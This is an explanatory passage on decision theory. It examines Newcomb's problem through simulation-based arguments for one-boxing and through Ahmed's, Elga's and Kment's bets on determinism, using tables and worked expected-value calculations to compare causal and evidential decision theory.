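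Aaronson proposed this idea in 2005 in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defined "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior", so a perfect simulation of a person is that person. He argued that predicting a person's choice of boxes is as hard as predicting anything else about her, because she could base the choice on any memory, and he called such a task "you-complete". He repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) and called it the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), by Neal, also included a version. In 1979, Lewis had imagined a predictor that made a replica of him and watched what it chose, but he did not consider that he might be the replica.

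Suppose that the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and that in either case she wants the original to have as much money as possible. One-boxing instead of two-boxing then has these effects:

| | She is the original | She is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **What one-boxing causes** | The original leaves the $1,000 behind | The predictor fills the opaque box |
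| **Change in the original's winnings** | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is the worse choice if she is the copy. CDT still recommends one-boxing at any probability of being the copy above 1 in 1,001. The gain under CDT does not depend on R, because each of the two changes in the table is the same whatever her counterpart does. Under EDT the gain is R × $999,000, nearly twice as much for a good simulation, because EDT also treats her choice as evidence about what her counterpart does.

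This argument for one-boxing does not require the chooser to influence the past. If she is the copy, the contents of the real box are not yet settled, so the second of the three claims that led to a contradiction is false of her. If she is the original, that claim is true. Aaronson says the argument sidesteps the mystery of free will, because how her free will could influence the simulation is no more mysterious than how it could influence her own brain. It remains undecided whether either act is open to her given the past.

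The argument also differs from Yudkowsky's, although both recommend one-boxing. Yudkowsky's chooser settles both her physical act and the forecast at once, but a chooser who may be a simulation can influence only one of them, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

### What the copy wants

The sum of $499,500 depends on the assumption that the copy cares how much the original wins. The copy will never spend any money itself, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. A chooser might therefore not care about the original's winnings if she were the copy. Her choice would then matter to her only if she were the original, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing.

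Aaronson simply assumes that the copy's goal is to maximise what the person in the real world earns, whereas Neal argues for this assumption. He thinks it would be bizarre for the copy to have no sympathy for the original, because it has almost exactly the same thoughts and can never be sure that it isn't the original. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about the exact person she is now would have no reason to care about her own future.

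This fits awkwardly with his own conditions, which say that a participant has no interest in what any other participant receives. He can answer that the copy is not another participant in the relevant sense. In any case, even slight concern for the original is enough. If the chooser is equally likely to be the original or the copy, one-boxing is better as long as she would, as the copy, value a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

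### Unreliable simulations

A simulating predictor may also be only moderately accurate. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails it simulates the chooser and fills it if the simulation takes only that box. The predictor is right half the time on heads and always on tails, so its accuracy R is 0.75.

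Estimating the probability that the chooser is the simulation has the same form as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers think she should give heads a probability of one-half when she wakes, and others, including Neal (2006), think one-third. In Newcomb's problem, the first answer gives the chooser a 1/4 probability of being the simulation and one-boxing an expected gain of $249,250. The second gives a probability of 1/3 and an expected gain of about $332,667. CDT recommends one-boxing under either answer, but it would recommend two-boxing to someone facing a statistical predictor with the same accuracy of 0.75.

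Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. Suppose that the original and all three copies take one box with the same probability p. A copy's choice makes a difference only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The chooser has a 3/4 chance of being a copy and a 1/4 chance of being the original, so by CDT's calculation one-boxing gains her:

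¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, where she is willing to randomise, so she should take both boxes about once in 6,000 games. The original then wins $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than if she always one-boxed. The gain is trivial, but it arises only because she and her copies can choose differently, so Neal thinks it refutes the idea that they are a single person who must always make the same choice.

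But by the same formula, one-boxing loses $250 if p is 0. A chooser who is sure that all her counterparts will two-box cannot fill the box with her single vote, so CDT tells her to two-box as well, and the original leaves with $1,000. CDT therefore supports two stable policies, nearly always one-boxing and always two-boxing. She could choose the one that pays more, as Neal does in a related problem, but then she is comparing policies for all her counterparts, not just the effects of her own act.

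A theorem by Cooper and colleagues has the same limit. They prove that, under certain conditions, CDT allows a chooser with suitable beliefs about being a copy to follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to in advance, though it may allow others too. One condition is that the forecast must not jump when she slightly changes her probability of one-boxing. Nozick's abrupt penalty for randomising breaks this condition.

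### Whether a good predictor needs a conscious copy

One reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to predict which boxes the chooser takes, which may depend on only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she *could* base her choice on any memory or feeling, so a predictor that reliably predicts her choice of boxes must be able to predict everything else about her too. But most people do not base their choice on a memory such as the number of letters in a childhood friend's name. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could just check whether the chooser knew and accepted it, without simulating her.

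Neal expects few people to waver for long over the standard problem. A predictor might therefore forecast most people's choices from their settled opinions and simulate in detail only those who keep changing their minds. To reach an accuracy of 0.9999, it would still have to be right about nearly all the waverers, so Neal may be right that near-perfect accuracy needs simulation. But a person with firm views about the boxes would have little reason to think that the predictor had simulated her. Her probability of being a simulated copy could be far below one-half, though CDT would recommend two-boxing only if it were below 1 in 1,001.

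A detailed simulation might also lack consciousness. A chooser who knew this would know that she was not the simulation, and Neal would then treat the forecast like one from statistics and take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps she should identify with the forecast anyway if it is sure to match what she does, since behaviour or function may be what makes something count as her. It is hard to accept that matching behaviour alone is enough, because a slip of paper with "one box" written on it also matches a one-boxer's choice without being her.

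Two-boxers can also object that the chooser must be the original, because in the problem she is told that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and a person who may be a simulation does not know this. Neal accepts this as a fair reading, but says that it makes a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy impossible. The predictor has to tell the copy the same story, which the copy falsely believes. If the original and the copy could somehow tell which they were, the original would have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, while the copy would take one box to get the real box filled, so the forecast would be wrong.

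## Bets on determinism, where the laws of nature act as the predictor

Someone who believes in determinism can face Newcomb's problem without a predictor. If the past and the laws of nature together determine what she will do, as she believes, then a bet about either can link her winnings to her choice as closely as a perfect prediction would. Arif Ahmed uses such bets to argue that CDT gives bad advice to people who believe in determinism, a fairly common philosophical view.

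### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes Suzie, who is certain that determinism is true and that she still chooses freely. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition P. Roughly, P is true if the past was going to make her lower her hand now. More exactly, it is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. She has to take one of the bets, and she signals which by raising or lowering her hand:

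| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise her hand** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **Lower her hand** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Raising her hand leaves Suzie $9 better off whether or not P is true, and nothing she does now affects the world of 10 million BC. If q is her probability that P is true, then under CDT raising is worth 11q − 1 dollars and lowering is worth 11q − 10, so CDT recommends raising whatever q is. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends a certain loss over a certain gain, while EDT recommends lowering her hand.

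Ahmed argues that CDT itself gives weight to the $10 win and the $10 loss, so a defender of CDT can't delete them from the table just because Suzie is certain that neither will happen. Suppose she will lower her hand. On Lewis's standard reading of "what if she had raised it?", the past stays the same until just before the act, when a small breach of the laws, such as one extra neuron firing, lets her raise her hand and win $10. So raising her hand is in effect a ten-to-one bet that the laws of nature are about to fail, and she is certain that they are not.

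The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, with raising taking the place of two-boxing. The certain loss is not really new, because a $2,000 entry fee would make every two-boxer with a perfect predictor lose $1,000 without changing the argument for two-boxing. Ahmed relies on two other differences. First, many thoughtful people defend two-boxing, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, thought that she should lower her hand. Supporters of CDT agreed and insisted that CDT must recommend it too. Second, a two-boxer can dismiss the perfect predictor as a fantasy, but some of Ahmed's friends share Suzie's beliefs.

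The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who discusses the bet on his blog, does not share the intuition about it. He objects to the rough wording, in which the past "causes" her to lower her hand. That wording implies that she will lower it, so she may well control whether it is true. The exact wording avoids this objection because it mentions only an ancient state of the world and the actual laws, but people who judged the case from the rough wording may have been answering a different question.

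Giving up determinism does not remove the problem entirely. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues that physical determinism is false, though it accepts that causes may act on people probabilistically. Ahmed has a version of the bet for probabilistic laws. Suppose the laws make a proposition Q about the distant past 80% likely to be false if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely to be true if she lowers it. Raising wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT again recommends raising, because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them win 20 cents. This version is less damaging to CDT, because it is an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor, and a two-boxer can accept the advice to raise.

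### Elga's bet on the laws

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, describes two problems for a person who thinks that a particular deterministic theory D, such as Newtonian mechanics, is probably true. In "betting on the laws", which he adapts from Ahmed, she raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. She cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should endorse the theory she believes, but CDT on Lewis's reading does not recommend it:

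1. Suppose that D is true and she will endorse it, so she is right. If she had denied it with the past unchanged, something would have broken D, and her denial would have been right as well.
2. Suppose that D is true and she will deny it, so she is wrong. If she had endorsed it with the past unchanged, something would have broken D, and her endorsement would have been wrong as well.
3. Suppose that D is false. Denying it is right, and endorsing it would normally have been wrong.

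Endorsing D and denying it do equally well if D is true, and denying it normally does better if D is false. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proves that denying D never does worse than endorsing it, so causal decision theory cannot require her to endorse D even if she is 99% sure of it.

Elga's other problem is "Newcomb on the past". Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. With the usual sums, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Raising her hand is like one-boxing, keeping it down is like two-boxing, and H being true is like the box being full. She can't influence the world of 1900, so by the dominance argument she should keep her hand down.

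Elga proves that no theory in a very large family can recommend both endorsing D and two-boxing. The family includes every theory that supposes an act is performed, works out how likely each outcome is on that supposition, and takes the average value. EDT and the standard forms of CDT all belong to it, and differ only in how they carry out the supposition. Some invented numbers make the proof easier to follow:

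1. Suppose that a theory recommends endorsing D, and that D has probability 0.9 on the supposition that she raises her hand.
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, then H is true as well. So H has a probability of at least 0.9 on that supposition.
3. If the theory also recommends two-boxing for prizes of every size, it cannot make H less likely on the supposition that she keeps her hand down. Otherwise, a large enough prize for H would outweigh the $1,000.
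4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, then D is false. So on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, D is false with a probability of at least 0.9.
5. Denying D is then at least as good a bet as endorsing it, so the theory does not recommend endorsing D after all.

EDT is consistent because it recommends one-boxing. Elga, who supports CDT, thinks there are respectable ways to give up each assumption behind the proof, and wishes he did not have to choose between them.

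### A different past or a broken law

The difficulty arises because CDT requires an agent to hold fixed whatever her act cannot affect. Schwarz explained it in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. A person choosing whether to raise her arm controls neither the past nor the laws, so she should apparently hold both fixed. But if determinism is true, only one act is consistent with both. To consider the other act, she has to suppose that the past was different or that a law is broken. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, describes the same choice as a source of trouble for CDT.

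This is the fatalist argument about the infallible predictor again, with the laws in the predictor's place. A compatibilist can accept that an act is free although it would have required a different past or a broken law. She still has to decide which of the two to suppose when she compares her options, and the answer affects what CDT advises:

| What CDT holds fixed | Ahmed's bet on the past | Betting on the laws | Newcomb on the past |
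|---|---|---|---|
| **The past (a law breaks)** | Raise, and lose $1 | Deny D | Two-box |
| **The laws (the past differs)** | Lower, and win $1 | Endorse D | One-box |

Holding the laws fixed looks better, since its only drawback here is that it leads to one-boxing in an artificial case. It also doesn't have to lead to one-boxing in the standard problem. If the chooser had acted differently, the past might have differed only slightly, and a predictor who relied on the chooser's birthplace, for instance, would probably have made the same forecast.

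But Kment describes a bet that defeats this approach too. Ahmed's proposition P specifies the *actual laws* and concerns whether they and the past determine the act, whereas Kment's proposition specifies the *actual past*. It is true if the laws of nature and the actual state of the world at noon yesterday determine that the agent does not raise her hand. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's. An agent who holds the laws fixed must treat this proposition as beyond her influence, so raising her hand looks $9 better whether the proposition is true or false. Yet she is again certain to lose $1 if she raises her hand.

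Another way to defend CDT is to say that Suzie's act does influence the past. This would follow from Huw Price's view that causes are just means to ends, and under CDT, she should then lower her hand. Ahmed objects that on this view every human act would cause all of its own causes, however ancient. He grants that readers who can believe this can keep CDT.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* tries to hold both the past and the laws fixed by letting the agent consider impossible worlds in which she does the other act anyway. She can then compare the two acts as usual, but CDT now relies on suppositions as strange as FDT's, in which a fixed computation gives a different answer.

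### Fusco: credences that shift with the choice

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) defends CDT by treating the laws as a predictor. Given the initial state of the world, the true laws yield a forecast of what a person will do. The person doesn't know the forecast, but she is confident that it matches her act, whatever she does. So as she leans towards raising her hand, she becomes surer that the laws predicted that she would. Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both his problems. Fusco replies that a person may start with the same probabilities in both but have different ones by the time she acts, because the prizes affect which way she leans.

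Two of her examples use predictors instead of laws. In one, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 for her in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. Let s be her credence that she will go. According to CDT, staying is worth 10(1 − s) dollars and going is worth 15s. If she starts at s = 0.25, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. Staying looks better, so she leans towards it, which lowers s and makes staying look better still.

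In the other example, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and she can collect another $5 in Secaucus if she goes. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is worth $5 more than staying whatever s is. So someone who starts at s = 0.25 stays in Hoboken in the earlier example and goes to Secaucus in this one. She follows CDT both times, even though no single set of final probabilities would support both choices.

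Fusco thinks that the same process lets a follower of CDT endorse D and also two-box. She also considers a case that combines Elga's two problems, where raising a hand costs the agent the $1,000 but wins a prize if D is true. The agent should keep her hand down if the prize is $100, but can raise it if the prize is $2,000. This is consistent with CDT, because two-boxing no longer dominates when the prize is more than $1,000.

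But shifting credences do not seem enough to justify endorsing D. Suppose she is 90% sure of D and has almost settled on endorsing it. She must then be at least 90% sure of H. If her act cannot affect H, then H stays at least that likely on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, and if H is true and her hand stays down, D is false. So denying D still looks at least as good as endorsing it, even at the end of her deliberation. To avoid this, Fusco has to let the past vary in the bet on the laws while holding it fixed in Newcomb on the past. Elga mentions such a theory, which would make different suppositions in different contexts, but notes that nobody has a general rule for choosing between them. Fusco also tries to stay neutral about whether a different act would have required a different past or different laws, which the bet on the laws makes difficult.

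Fusco's account of choice under determinism is more persuasive. Even if one of an agent's options is impossible, her decision determines which one she justifiably believes is impossible, because her belief about what she will do follows her decision. This resembles Joyce's earlier reply to Jeffrey, and it gives the agent control even though not all her options are open. On Fusco's account, the agent therefore takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if she is certain of determinism.

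Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, raises a problem for the way many people state the dispute. She considers three quantities: how likely a state is given an act, how likely it is that the state would result if the agent performed the act, and how likely the agent would think this after learning that she had performed it. Fusco argues that, on assumptions shared by followers of CDT and their critics, the three must be equal. But CDT requires them to differ in Newcomb's problem. At R = 0.99, a full box is 99% likely given one-boxing, but an undecided chooser is supposed to think it only 50% likely that she would find the box full if she took only that box. The argument threatens versions of CDT that use counterfactuals, but it does not settle whether the chooser's act affects what is in the box.

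### Kment: a different rule for agents who think their acts are determined

Kment thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's bets support EDT, so he combines the two theories. Under his rule, an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is *possible* given those facts. If she is certain that the facts leave both acts open, this assumption adds nothing, and the rule agrees with CDT. If she is certain that they determine her act, an act is possible only if she will perform it. Assuming that it is possible then amounts to assuming that she performs it, and the rule agrees with EDT. If she is unsure, the value of an act is a weighted average of its values under the two theories.

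Suzie is certain that the past and the laws determine what she does, so she lowers her hand and wins $1. In Newcomb's problem, take a chooser who faces a 99% predictor and thinks at first that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty:

| What she believes about her act | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts beyond her influence determine it** | $990,000 | $11,000 |
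| **They leave both acts open** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A small suspicion that her act is determined is enough to change what Kment's rule recommends. Suppose she gives this probability d, and thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not her act is determined. The determined case then has a weight of d ÷ (2 − d) for each act, and the rule recommends one-boxing once d is above about 0.002, or 1 in 490. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure that their acts are not determined, so the rule recommends one-boxing to almost everybody.

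Worse, the rule requires anyone who is certain that her acts are determined to follow EDT in all her decisions. If Nozick's man with two possible fathers is a determinist, he should then play baseball, at least in the version where the gene shows only in his final decision. Nozick found that reasoning wild, and believing in determinism does not make it sensible.

Kment considers a related objection, that the values of the acts change too abruptly. Suppose the chooser thinks that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 without determining it. The values of her two acts are $500,000 and $501,000, and they stay the same as the chance rises to 0.99999 and beyond. When she becomes certain that the past determines her act, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Fischer's advice changes at a similar point, when it becomes impossible for a predictor to err. Kment replies that the jump in values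 follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible. This explains the jump, but it gives someone who doubts that an agent should make that assumption no reason to accept the jump.

Kment's rule doesn't always recommend endorsing a theory that the agent believes. In one of his examples, an agent thinks it 60% likely that D is true and determines that she will deny it, 10% likely that D is true and determines that she will endorse it, and 30% likely that D is false and her choice is open. To evaluate endorsing D, she assumes that she can endorse it, which rules out the 60% case. The probability that D is true is then 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4. To evaluate denying D, she assumes that she can deny it, which rules out the 10% case. The probability that D is false is then 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3. Under the rule, she should therefore deny a theory that she thinks is 70% likely to be true. Kment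 finds this plausible on reflection, but it resembles the advice that made CDT look wrong about the laws.

His theory also does not settle whether a determined act can be free. Believing that her act is determined changes how she should choose, even if it gives her no reason to think she isn't choosing.

### Setting aside closed options

Joyce replied to Ahmed in 2016 that if the laws are deterministic, an agent isn't really facing a decision, because one of her apparent options is closed to her, even though she does not know which. She should therefore ignore the possibility of determinism and choose as if both options were open. Someone highly confident but not certain of determinism would then consider only the cases where it is false, and raise her hand in Ahmed's bet. In Newcomb's problem, she would consider only the cases where both acts are open, and take both boxes.

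This reply makes the free-choice idealisation a condition for using CDT. If Suzie is certain of determinism, she has no cases left to consider. Fusco has some sympathy with the reply, at least for an agent who cannot choose which act she believes she is bringing about.

Kment points out that the past might determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it, which is what a compatibilist would say. He also has a bet that makes the advice look reckless:

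| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on determinism** | Wins $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Bet against determinism** | Loses $1,000,000 | Wins $1 |

Suppose she is nearly certain that determinism is true. If she ignores the column where her options are closed, she bets against determinism because that bet wins $1 in the only case she considers, and she almost certainly loses $1,000,000. Ahmed adds that on a view like Joyce's, any evidence for determinism would be evidence that CDT does not apply to real people, who want advice about their choices whether or not those choices are open in this sense.

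Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, set aside fewer outcomes. As Kment explains, their theory drops an outcome if the agent is certain that her act could lead to it only by breaking the actual laws, though they leave open whether other outcomes should be dropped too. On this theory, Suzie ignores the $10 she might win by raising her hand and the $10 she might lose by lowering it, so she lowers it. They hope to keep two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they can. If the laws themselves guarantee a correct forecast, a two-boxer could find $1,000,000 only by breaking a law, so the theory drops that outcome and recommends one-boxing.

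Kment also shows that adding a coin toss can defeat the theory. Suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Since P is false whenever she raises her hand, raising it wins 40% of the time and keeping it down wins 60% of the time. But depending on the coin, she could win or lose with either act without breaking any law. So the theory excludes neither outcome, and it recommends raising her hand.

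### Knowledge that comes from the future

Predictors and laws both connect a choice with something that came before it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers the opposite arrangement, in which a future event causes a person's knowledge of it, perhaps through a time traveller or an oracle who sees the future. Gallow argues that such knowledge creates no new problems for CDT.

In one of his examples, Santa has left two gifts, a toy and a lump of coal, one for you and one for your sister. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and the oracle tells you that the gift you put it on contains the toy. It is tempting to put the sticker on your own gift. Hitchcock's theory requires you to do so if you want the toy, but according to CDT it makes no difference, because the sticker does not change what is inside. Gallow thinks the temptation comes from an illusion of control.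 You control what you have reason to believe about the gift and mistake this for control over its contents.

He recommends imagining a better-informed onlooker. Suppose you can see inside both gifts, and your sister would pay $90 to put the sticker on hers. Whatever you see, she would be wasting her money. Two-boxers can say the same about someone who leaves $1,000 behind to get good news about the opaque box.

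Foreknowledge can also create what Gallow calls a fatalistic illusion. A pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it. The armour would cost his life savings, and he values his life ten times as much. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He may conclude that he doesn't need the armour, but he knows only that he will survive, not that he would survive without it. If he buys the armour and lives, the armour probably saved him.

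According to CDT, he should buy the armour if he is more than 20% confident that he will, and should not if he is less confident. Gallow regards this dependence on a person's own predictions as a defect in CDT. But he points out that it also occurs with ordinary predictors, as in the case of Death and the two cities, so foreknowledge isn't the cause.

Gallow answers the conflict between freedom and prediction most directly with a choice between $1 and $100, in which an oracle says you will take the $1. He thinks you should still take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither what you want nor what each option would give you. If you do take the $1, you may have known that you would, but it was not inevitable. Had you taken the $100, the oracle would have said something else or been mistaken, and either way you would not have known that you would take the $1. He compares someone who takes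 the $1 because of the prophecy to a man who knows he will sleep through an important meeting and uses this as an excuse to stay in bed.

This answer works well for an oracle, whose knowledge depends on the choice, but it is harder to apply to Suzie. If you had taken the $100, at worst the oracle would have made a mistake, whereas if Suzie had acted otherwise, either a law of nature would have failed or the world would have been different on Christmas Day in 10 million BC.
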